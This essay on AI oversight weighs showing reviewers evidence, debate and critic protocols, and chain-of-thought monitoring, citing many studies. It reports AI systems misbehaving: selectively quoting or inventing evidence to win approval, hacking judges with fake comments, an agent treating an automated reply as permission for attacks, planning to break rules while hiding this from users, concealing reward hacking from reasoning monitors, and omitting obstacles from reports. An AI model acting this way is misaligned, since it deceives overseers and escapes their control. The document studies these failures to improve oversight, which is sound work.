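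The evidence came from that same run, so when the assistant's verdict was wrong, reviewers who saw only evidence were reading quotations it had chosen. They still did no worse than unassisted reviewers, perhaps because the quotations contained facts that the assistant had misread. Jain and colleagues recognize that this complicates their measure of over-reliance, which counts the assistant as wrong if its final verdict is wrong, even if the evidence it found is sound.

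The encouraging result for evidence comes from an assistant whose mistakes were unintentional. An agent optimizing for approval would be a harder test, because it might choose quotations that support its case as carefully as it words its argument.

### A study in which explanations did no measurable harm

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that explanations increase over-reliance. In the study, 208 people saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two short evidence documents they could open on the same screen. The AI was wrong about four of the claims. People had up to five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

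One group, whose explanation only restated the AI's verdict and certainty, accepted wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time. The rate was 39.5% for a group that read why the AI had reached its verdict, and 32.1% for a group that read what made the AI more or less certain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, includes the final version of the study and reports that these differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.307).

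The study is too small to rule out a meaningful effect. Even if we treat each decision as independent, the group that saw an explanation of the verdict could plausibly have anywhere from 4 points fewer wrong acceptances to 12 points more than the group that didn't. That range includes the 11-point gap that Si and colleagues found when they added explanations to passages.

This study also lacked an unassisted group for comparison, since everyone saw the AI's verdict and its certainty. In the DeepMind study, a verdict and confidence score alone made people significantly worse than unassisted reviewers when the AI was wrong. All three of Warren and colleagues' groups might therefore have over-relied on the AI by about the same amount. Their result suggests that an explanation adds little harm once people have seen the verdict and can read the evidence, but it can't show that seeing an AI's case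 is harmless.

The documents probably helped too, because they were short and often openly contradicted the AI's mistakes. In one case, the AI was 78% certain that Lagan Valley was not one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland, but reviewers could read in one of the two documents that it was "fair to say" it was. This example shows how the documents could help, but few approval decisions come with a paragraph that settles the question so plainly.

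People opened the documents, and 64% read both for every claim. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that people looked more often because the documents were on the same screen, and perhaps because fact-checking felt more important than answering questions. People could also easily be cautious by asking for more research without saying what was true.

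The explanations quoted the documents, so readers could compare the two. Some participants said this helped them notice errors in the AI's logic. But explanations also made people less likely to open all the evidence. They did so 55% to 57% of the time in the two groups with explanations, compared with 83% in the group without. This did not measurably increase wrong acceptances in this study, but it might if the crucial sentence were in a document that people skipped.

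Sun reports that people agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they used the evidence and 64% of the time when they didn't. The evidence may have made them more critical, but people who already doubted the verdict may also have been more likely to consult the evidence. Those who trusted the AI more did tend to use the evidence less, so the reviewers who most need it may benefit least from having it on the screen.

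### Who chooses the evidence?

A plain search program can select passages without favoring one side. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about conservation. The researchers had planted errors in about 30% of the facts. One group had the full article, another had three paragraphs picked by a standard keyword-matching formula, and the third had an AI's explanation of why the extracted fact was right.

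People shown the three paragraphs judged answers about as accurately as people shown the full article, and faster. People shown the AI's explanations were also fast, but they accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. This happened even though the AI, when asked to justify a wrong answer, sometimes explained why the answer was wrong, and the researchers left those explanations in. For more complex answers, such as an article's main finding, the full text may be the safer choice.

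Keyword matching can also favor the AI's answer. The program searched for paragraphs that resembled the answer, so a wrong answer could bring up the passages that seemed to fit it best. But the program wasn't choosing passages to get people to accept the answer, as an AI that selects evidence for its own work might.

Suppose 20 passages bear on a claim, of which five support it and 15 contradict it. If someone picks three at random, the chance that all three support the claim is less than 1%. An AI arguing for the claim can simply select three that do. The DeepMind program that checked quotations word for word would accept all three, because the quotations are genuine. A reviewer who treats them as a fair sample would be almost certain of a claim that most of the passages contradict.

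An AI can quote selectively and mislead a reviewer unintentionally. One of the claims in Warren and colleagues' study was that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, and the AI judged it true. One document said "Yes, but not all tea bags", and then that most brands use mesh bags containing plastic. The AI's explanation quoted the sentence about most brands but left out the one before it, which contradicted the claim. The documents came from companies that sell plastic-free tea bags, so the AI was selecting from evidence already presented by interested parties.

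Warren and colleagues warn that selective quotation could be very persuasive, especially when documents are long or complex. After they removed the names of the sources, some participants treated numbers as a sign of reliability. An AI choosing evidence to win approval would therefore benefit from including many statistics. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a trained model persuaded an evaluator with statistics it invented. Real but unrepresentative statistics might work just as well, and they would pass a check of the source.

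Evidence also has to be in a form that people can use. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) compared two ways of supporting a chatbot's claims about data: citations that opened a small window with the steps and results of the analysis, and the program code. People rated incorrect claims as less accurate when they had the citations than when they had the code, presumably because the steps were easier to follow. In the branch example, a table of last-change dates would probably be more useful than the raw output of the command that produced the dates.

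### Does "evidence, not argument" hold?

"Evidence, not argument" holds up fairly well as advice about what to show someone judging an uncertain case. Studies by three separate teams found that people caught fewer of an AI's errors when shown its supported verdicts or explanations than when shown passages from the sources. Warren and colleagues' result doesn't overturn this, since all their participants had both the evidence and the verdict. The weakest part of the case is the claim that people are more accurate with evidence than when working alone, because that advantage disappeared once reviewers had practice.

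The rule is probably too broad, because the DeepMind results give more reason to remove a supported verdict than to remove all the reasoning. "These two sources give different figures" is reasoning, but it points the reviewer to something they can check, whereas "The sources confirm the claim" gives them a conclusion to accept. A reviewer who can't interpret the evidence unaided may need the first kind of sentence.

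In another respect the rule is too weak, because it doesn't say who picks the evidence. If the agent under review picks it, the agent can argue its case through what it selects. The application can fetch the evidence instead, as Claude Code does when it checks for unsaved changes. When there is too much material to show, a random sample or a neutral search is safer than the agent's own selection, and the reviewer should be able to open the rest.

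None of these experiments tested evidence that an AI had selected to win approval. Researchers could test this by rewarding a model for getting its answers accepted while letting it communicate only through genuine quotations. One group of reviewers would see the quotations the model selected, and another would see passages from an ordinary search. If the first group approved many more wrong answers, hiding the model's prose would not be enough to protect reviewers from its argument.

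## Is it safer to let an opposing AI answer the argument?

If the agent under review picks the evidence, a reviewer who doesn't know the material can't tell what it left out, but a second AI might. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving an AI an opponent with a reason to attack its argument, so that the judge hears both the argument and the best reply to it.

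"AI safety via debate" proposes a game in which two AIs each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and one AI's win is the other's loss. Each AI chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One AI recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first AI says the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second AI replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports, but can easily look up how long expedited service takes.

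The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate why this might be true with a counting problem. Suppose an AI states how many of the numbers up to about a million are prime. Testing them all would take too long, so the opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The AI then splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 rounds only one number is left, so the judge only has to check some sums and test that number.

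In complexity theory terms, a judge with limited time who hears from one AI can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy. Real debaters aren't perfect, and real judges tend to accept arguments for what they already believe.

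In the earlier branch example, opening one branch at random had only a 1/40 chance of finding the one still in use. An opposing AI that knows which branch that is can name it, so the reviewer has to open only that one. If the AI doesn't know, its guess is no better than picking a branch at random.

The judge also needs some evidence that neither side can fake. For example, two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

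### A fair comparison

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, because the two differ mainly in whether the AI has an opponent. Making the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time gives the judge no reason to trust it in advance. It also matches debate, where one of the two debaters always defends the wrong answer.

The objection is that a real AI chooses which answer to defend. Suppose the best argument for the right answer would convince a judge 80% of the time, and the best argument for the wrong answer 60% of the time. If a coin toss assigns the consultant's answer, the judge is right 60% of the time (the average of 80% and 40%). In open consultancy, where the consultant picks the answer it can defend best, the judge is right 80% of the time. An experiment that assigns answers would therefore make consultancy look much worse than it is.

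But open consultancy is also riskier. If a consultant can convince the judge of the wrong answer 80% of the time and of the right answer 60% of the time, the judge is right 40% of the time when the consultant's position is assigned at random, but only 20% of the time when the consultant chooses the more convincing answer.

Khan, who led one of the experiments below, objected that how convincing an argument is depends on which other arguments the reader sees. A non-expert shown only one proof might accept that the square root of 3 is rational as easily as that it is irrational. Someone who sees both proofs has to compare them and can accept only one.

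*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, including mathematics and coding. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone. One of the researchers later acknowledged that judges were somewhat less accurate in open debate than in open consultancy, although the debaters in the experiment could never both argue for the same answer.

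Part of this dispute goes away if we separate the cases where the consultant was right from those where it was wrong, because the results for each don't depend directly on how often the experimenters made the consultant lie.

### People judging stories they hadn't read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The debaters could read the full story and show the judge short quotations, which the software confirmed were genuine. Most of the human debaters were undergraduates on New York University's debate team.

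Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a human consultant (p = 0.04). Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. If consultants were honest in half of the sessions, judges wrongly rejected about 12% of the honest ones. In debates, judges chose the wrong side 16% of the time. If we treat one debater as the party being judged and the other as its critic, adding the critic cut false approvals from 40% to 16% and may have raised false rejections slightly, from 12% to 16%.

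The judges' mistakes help explain the difference. In about half of the 25 or so mistakes in consultancy, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, the other side could quote that evidence. Almost half of the mistakes in debate involved an honest debater who failed to use important evidence, and in a quarter of them the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply.

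When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 debated poorly, quoting less than people did and often repeating itself. It was also bad at misleading judges, so an opponent had less to correct. Judges were right more often when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

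*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of stories with stronger AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the most persuasive one. Human judges were wrong in 12% of these debates and 22% of consultancies. People who had only the question and the two answers were wrong 40% of the time.

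The agent in an earlier example was dangerous because its argument was chosen as the most persuasive of many drafts. Khan and colleagues varied the number of drafts and used other models as judges. As expected, the judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but they became more accurate when debaters were. Selection made both debaters more convincing, but it helped the one defending the right answer more, presumably because the story contained better quotations for that side.

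This depends on the quotations being genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that a debater could otherwise invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell.

In both studies, the debaters also gave judges access to a text that the judges couldn't read. Some of the benefit probably came from this access, which a good search program would also provide. A developer who can open the server's list of branches needs less of this help.

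### People who already have an opinion

Reviewers often have a view before they hear any argument, whereas nobody has strong prior beliefs about an obscure science fiction story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after a session with one or two copies of GPT-4o, which had access to relevant sources.

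Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

| What judges heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant defending the truth | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant defending a falsehood | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 63% | 70% |

A lone consultant was very persuasive whether or not it was right. When it was wrong and the judge started out right, it talked the judge out of the correct answer about half the time. Judges chose the wrong answer in 63% of sessions with a wrong consultant and in 30% of debates.

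These figures also allow an estimate of how much the complaint about assigned falsehoods matters. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time, which is better than with debate. But they would be right 90% of the time if they accepted all its answers. One-sided advice from a reliable AI can therefore lead to higher average accuracy than debate while leaving reviewers much worse at catching the AI's errors, which is their purpose.

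Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was 15 points for the mainstream group but only 5 points for the sceptics, and the 5-point advantage could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The advantage was smaller for sceptics because consultancy also made them more accurate, while it made the mainstream group less accurate.

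Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked each participant to judge one question about an obscure technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 served as the debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

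This evidence is weaker than it looks. The study split 507 participants across five conditions, and the percentages imply only 92 in this debate condition and 80 in consultancy. The debate group also started 10 points lower. People who are guessing tend to drift back towards 50% when they guess again, so part of the gain may not come from the debate. The 9-point gap in final scores could easily be due to chance, and the debate group's 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

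Still, debate scored 9 or 10 points higher than consultancy in all four studies except the 2023 test with GPT-4. The size of the advantage depends on having the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, but the results show that an opponent protects people from a persuasive falsehood.

Carro and colleagues also found that taking a vote among several people who had read the same debate, and giving more weight to those who were more confident, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not raise accuracy further.

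### Checking a claim or summarising testimony

AI will judge most AI output, because people don't have time to read it all. Debate doesn't reliably help AI judges. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

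*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a possible explanation. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. Both the critic and the consultant in the comparison argued from their own assessment of what was right, so the complaint about assigned falsehoods does not apply.

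When only the proposer argued, the judge became more likely to agree with it, whether or not the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, where the rate of false approvals fell by 7 to 10 points and false rejections stayed about the same. A second consultant did not have this effect in the programming tests, so the benefit there didn't come just from giving the judge more to read.

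In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judge also used the criticism differently in these pairings. Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list, and the critic says it returns 0 when every number is negative. The judge can treat this as a claim to check and work through the program with a list such as −3 and −1, or it can treat it as testimony and note that the proposer and critic disagree and that the critic sounds more credible.

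The study measured how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done their own checking. In the three successful pairings, they nearly always had. But one of the other judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and in only 16% to 31% with one. It seems to have relied on the critic instead of checking for itself, which a tired human reviewer could easily do too.

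With only five pairings, the study can't show whether the critic's skill or the judge's checking matters more, since both were missing in the same two cases. The explanation is plausible, but it needs testing on more models and on tasks without clear right answers.

The study also found that showing the judge only the solution and one critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate. The two formats led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. The proposer's defence of its work added no measurable benefit.

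### Training against an opponent

The AI debaters so far had no training in debate, and the judge's mistakes had no effect on them. During training, a model can learn which mistakes its judge makes and exploit them instead of improving at the task. This is called judge hacking, and the earlier prosecutor experiment is an extreme example of it.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that models trained to win debates made their judges more accurate, but each debater had an assigned side. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a setting closer to ordinary training, in which a model solves hard mathematics problems and a weaker, fixed model judges whether the answers are correct. RLAIF is RLHF with feedback from an AI instead of a person.

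Without a critic, the model soon learned to hack the judge, and its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. Less than a third of the way through training, it was adding fake comments from the judge to about 90% of its solutions. The judge's analysis became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model didn't develop the same tricks, although it still skipped steps. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers. It then stayed near that peak, which matters more because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training and may continue for too long.

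However, the critic also learned to hack the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it soon won almost every time because the judge favored long texts. Kenton and colleagues then penalized critiques over 50, 100 or 150 words, which kept the game balanced. With the 150-word limit, the critic still used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, though the accuracy of the solutions didn't fall. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without such limits. The drawback of a limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

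In some runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and report only serious flaws. But it was rewarded for rejections, so by the end of training it rarely conceded, whatever its instructions. An objection from such a critic is almost no evidence of a flaw by itself, because the critic would have objected to a correct solution too. The objection is useful only if the reviewer checks its content.

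When Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker by removing its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic often bluffed, making up quotations from the solution and claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply to the critique then made the judge more accurate. Replies made no difference in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, but that study's critics weren't trained, and they mostly erred by approving wrong answers and seldom invented flaws. Letting the solver reply may matter more when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't check what it says.

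It is also unclear how far these results extend beyond mathematics. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by another team in which answers became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism. They suggest that the results differed because the other team used easier problems and weaker models. Neither team has tested tasks where people disagree about what counts as correct.

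### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate may fail even with two honest, well-trained debaters and a careful judge if the critic knows an argument is wrong but can't find the error. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They found it in debates between people about physics questions, where a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

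A simple example uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and splits the argument into two steps, one claiming that there are no factors between 1 and some value X, and the other that there are none between X and the number itself. The honest debater knows that one of these steps is false but can't tell which. If it guesses, the dishonest debater splits that step into two smaller ranges, and the honest debater faces the same problem again. The method that reduced a million numbers to one in the earlier counting example fails here because it relied on the opponent always being able to say which half was wrong.

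A judge can't safely side with a critic just because the critic is sure there is an error somewhere, since a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Either way, the judge would see a complicated argument, one party who says it is probably sound, and another who says it probably contains a mistake. If the argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking ten at random finds the mistake only 1% of the time.

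Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard and become suspicious. But they found it much harder to tell the dishonest physics arguments from honest ones.

In their method for building such arguments, the dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. It argues for that claim, then repeats the process. If its answer is wrong, it soon has many plausible claims, about half of them false, and doesn't need to know which ones. An AI could build an argument like this unintentionally, by adding reasonable-sounding steps until they supported its conclusion.

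*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the critic's task. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong.

Suppose a false claim depends on ten smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator says that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each smaller claim is then 90% likely to be true, but the original claim, which needs all ten, is certainly false. The prover must pick one of the ten and bet that 90% is too low or too high. If it bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it gains

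0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Betting that 90% is too high also gains nothing on average. The prover can gain only if it knows more than the estimator about where the flaw is, so it can no longer win with an argument that confuses them both. In the full version, the AIs keep dividing the chosen claim until a person can judge what is left.

This method reduces false approvals, but it also rejects more correct arguments. If an honest prover relies on ten claims that must all be true, an estimator can cast a little doubt on each and make the conclusion look unlikely. The honest prover therefore needs an argument that still holds when some of its claims are wrong. For example, if 40 out of 60 studies show that a drug works, a majority still does even if nine of the 40 turn out to be flawed.

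Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a software reviewer may be unable to find a bug but can often say where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. The coding agent would then win approval with a set of tests that together make a serious bug unlikely, even if no single test settles the question. This would reward the agent for providing more evidence rather than a better explanation.

This is a mathematical result that has not yet been tested in a working system. It assumes that people judge the final small claims correctly and that training finds something close to the best strategies. The estimator's computation also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so that number has to stay small. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of an argument that can survive small errors.

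### When an opponent is better than silence

None of these debate experiments tested whether people do better with a debate than with the evidence alone. In the DeepMind study of fact-checking, showing people two opposed outputs removed over-reliance but left them no more accurate than people working alone. So there is much better evidence that debate beats a one-sided argument than that it beats showing no argument.

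Withholding the AI's argument is probably enough when the evidence is short and the reviewer knows what to look for. A developer who can see when each branch last changed doesn't need two AIs to argue about it, and reading their arguments takes time the developer could spend checking.

An opponent helps more when the evidence is too long to read or when the reviewer doesn't know what is missing. In the earlier example, an opponent that searched the project might find the automated build, whereas hiding the agent's reassurance would not tell the developer about it. An opponent can also help when the work itself is misleading. For instance, it could have suggested harder tests for the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

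Letting an opposing AI answer the argument works only if this critic notices what the agent missed. Opposed interests give the critic a reason to look for mistakes, as in the economic models of competing advocates, but two copies of the same model may share a blind spot. A critic that reads only the agent's summary may also repeat the agent's mistake, so it should have its own access to the evidence.

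False alarms are a bigger problem in everyday approvals than in these experiments, where wrong answers were common. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and a critic objects to nine of them and to 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer sees about 59 objections, of which only nine are justified. After a few days, many reviewers would start to ignore them. A critic that almost never concedes, like the one Kenton and colleagues trained, would be useless for live approvals. It would be better to reward the critic for being right, including when it correctly raises no objection.

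A review interface can also show an opposing AI's critique while withholding the agent's own argument. Of the successful designs in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the one that used the fewest resources showed the judge the solution and one critique, without the proposer's defence. In the branch case, the developer would see the delete command, the list of dates, and a short note from the critic that a colleague changed one of the branches yesterday. The developer can check that change on the server. The interface would not show the agent's claim that the user already approved the deletion.

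For high-stakes actions, I expect a critic alone to work better than either a full debate or silence, as long as the critic has to point to something the reviewer can check. But the critic may be wrong in a way that only the agent can explain.

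## When does a reviewer need to read the AI's own reasons?

Suppose an agent asks a developer for permission to delete several branches, and a critic reports that a colleague changed one of them yesterday. The agent has read the change, which was a note saying that the work had moved elsewhere and the branch could be deleted. If the interface hides the agent's reasons, the developer will probably refuse a sound request.

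A reviewer most needs to read the AI's own words when they contain facts that the action doesn't show, when the AI wrote them to work out a problem rather than to win approval, or when the work is itself an argument, such as a research report. These cases support full information better than Good's theorem does, because they don't depend on the reviewer being hard to persuade.

### Turning a claim into a pointer

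A command rarely shows where its details came from. For example, Claude Code's automated approver sometimes can't distinguish a job name the agent found from one the agent made up. A command that deletes 40 remote branches also doesn't show whether the user named the branches, the agent found them in a search, or the agent guessed.

The agent could write "approved in message 14" instead of "The user already approved this", and the application could show message 14 beside the command, using its own record of the conversation. If that message is "yes, delete them", the developer also needs to see message 13, in which the agent proposed deleting three local branches. The user approved deleting those, but not the remote branches. The agent wrote message 13, so a rule that hid all the agent's text would also hide what the user had agreed to.

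A pointer also shows who gave an approval. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes simulated security tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking software and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A reviewer who read only that the agent had permission might let it continue, but could tell from the reply itself that nobody had approved the attack.

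Other reasons can become pointers in the same way.

| The agent's reason | What the application shows | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved this | Messages 13 and 14 | Whether the approval covers these branches |
| Nobody uses these branches | Last-change dates for all 40 | Whether any are recent |
| These are the branches the user meant | The search pattern and everything it matched | Whether it caught too much |
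| We can undo the deletion | The backup's date and contents | Whether the branches are in it |

In the earlier worked example, the reviewer lost 180 units per 100 requests by trusting justifications that the agent could write for anything. Suppose the reviewer instead approves an action only if the agent can point to a user message that covers it. The agent can do so for 81 of the 90 harmless actions but only one of the ten harmful ones, where the user approved something they had misunderstood. The reviewer then makes one false approval and nine false rejections and loses 28 units, compared with 90 for refusing everything. These figures are invented, but the reason for the improvement is general. As long as the application keeps the record, an agent that claims the user approved can't change what the user wrote.

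The agent still chooses what to point to. It may cite the user's approval of the deletion in message 14 even though the user changed their mind in message 20, so the application should also look for later messages on the subject. Pointers also can't help with a problem that the agent leaves out of its report. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, those two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

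Some useful statements can't be checked against any record. If the agent writes "I took 'old branches' to include the ones on the server", nobody can look that up, but the developer who typed the instruction knows at once whether that interpretation is right. A colleague reviewing the request would have to ask the developer. Showing this sentence carries little risk, since it mostly gives the reader a chance to object.

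### Reasoning written to solve the problem

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, helps the model do the task and can show things that the action and final message don't. If a model needs to work out a plan in text, the plan will appear there, even if it is bad.

*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, gives the example of an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its chain of thought, the agent identified the rule that applied and a way to comply with it, then planned to break the rule and hide this from the user. Its message to the user mentioned none of this. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that models planning to subvert a coding task often stated their intention openly, with phrases like "Let's hack".

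The reasoning can matter even when the model behaves well. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Google's model decides against tampering with a compiler, the software that turns code into a working program. It reasoned that it would otherwise "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A reviewer who read this might wonder what the model would do if it expected nobody to find out, a concern that the action alone would not raise.

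A safety evaluator has a strong reason to read everything, because a model may write that it suspects it is being tested. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports an OpenAI study of how often six models did this. They wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes of real coding work that OpenAI examined. Good behaviour in that test is therefore weaker evidence about real use than it seems, and an evaluator who looked only at the behaviour would not have seen why.

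### What happens when training rewards good-looking reasoning

The chain of thought is informative partly because nobody has rewarded the model for making it look good. If training penalizes reasoning that mentions a bad plan, the model can avoid the penalty by dropping the plan or by keeping it but not mentioning it. A judge that reads only the text can't tell which the model did, so it rewards both.

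Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning during one training run. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how training scores the work, for instance by writing a program that recognizes the tests instead of solving the problem. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

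| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Shortcuts probably became more common, but a developer who watched only the wording, which fell by 61%, would have concluded that they were becoming much rarer. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. The reasoning remained useful because the model still mentioned the other 80, but someone reading it would miss roughly four times as many shortcuts as at the start.

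In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the amount of text about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This was only one small run, and another might show a larger or smaller effect.

Dragan and Popa give this as a reason Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI had made a similar recommendation in 2025, after finding that penalizing "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intent. The same advice applies to any review system whose decisions feed back into training, because if reviewers reject work over alarming sentences in the reasoning, future models will learn to leave such sentences out.

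Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough to keep it informative. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra could change its reasoning on instruction in 60.9% of tests with medium-length reasoning, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, Gemini 4 Argon can also often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This weakness offers some protection for now, since the most dangerous plans are probably hard tasks, but it will offer less as models get better at working without writing out their reasoning.

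### Private reasoning can still persuade

One test suggests that a model's chain of thought can mislead a reviewer even though the model didn't write it for the reviewer. Exame reports that the UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions during a security simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning.

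This comparison is cleaner than Anthropic's test of its approver, which added the agent's messages and the tool results at the same time. But OpenAI, which published the result, did not report how many records it covers or explain why the monitor got worse. The reasoning may have made the violations sound acceptable, or the extra text may have made them harder to notice. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. In other tests that Exame mentions, reading the reasoning helped monitors notice problems they missed when they saw only the actions.

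A model can also persuade itself. *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how DeepSeek v4 Pro used motivated rough calculations to convince itself that it might have succeeded at a task. A reviewer who follows those calculations line by line may be convinced too, even though nobody was trying to convince them.

A model's stated reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, which Exame also describes, researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications. If a model's reasoning shows no sign of a bad motive, that is therefore weak evidence that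 it didn't have one.

These findings fit the rule suggested earlier, that an agent's text should be able to count against an action but never for it. Two judges could apply this rule, with one seeing only the actions, the other reading the reasoning, and the system stopping an action if either objects. The system can't miss more violations than the first judge would miss alone, so in the institute's test it would have missed at most 19% of them, however badly the second judge did. The drawback is that a false alarm from either judge also stops the action.

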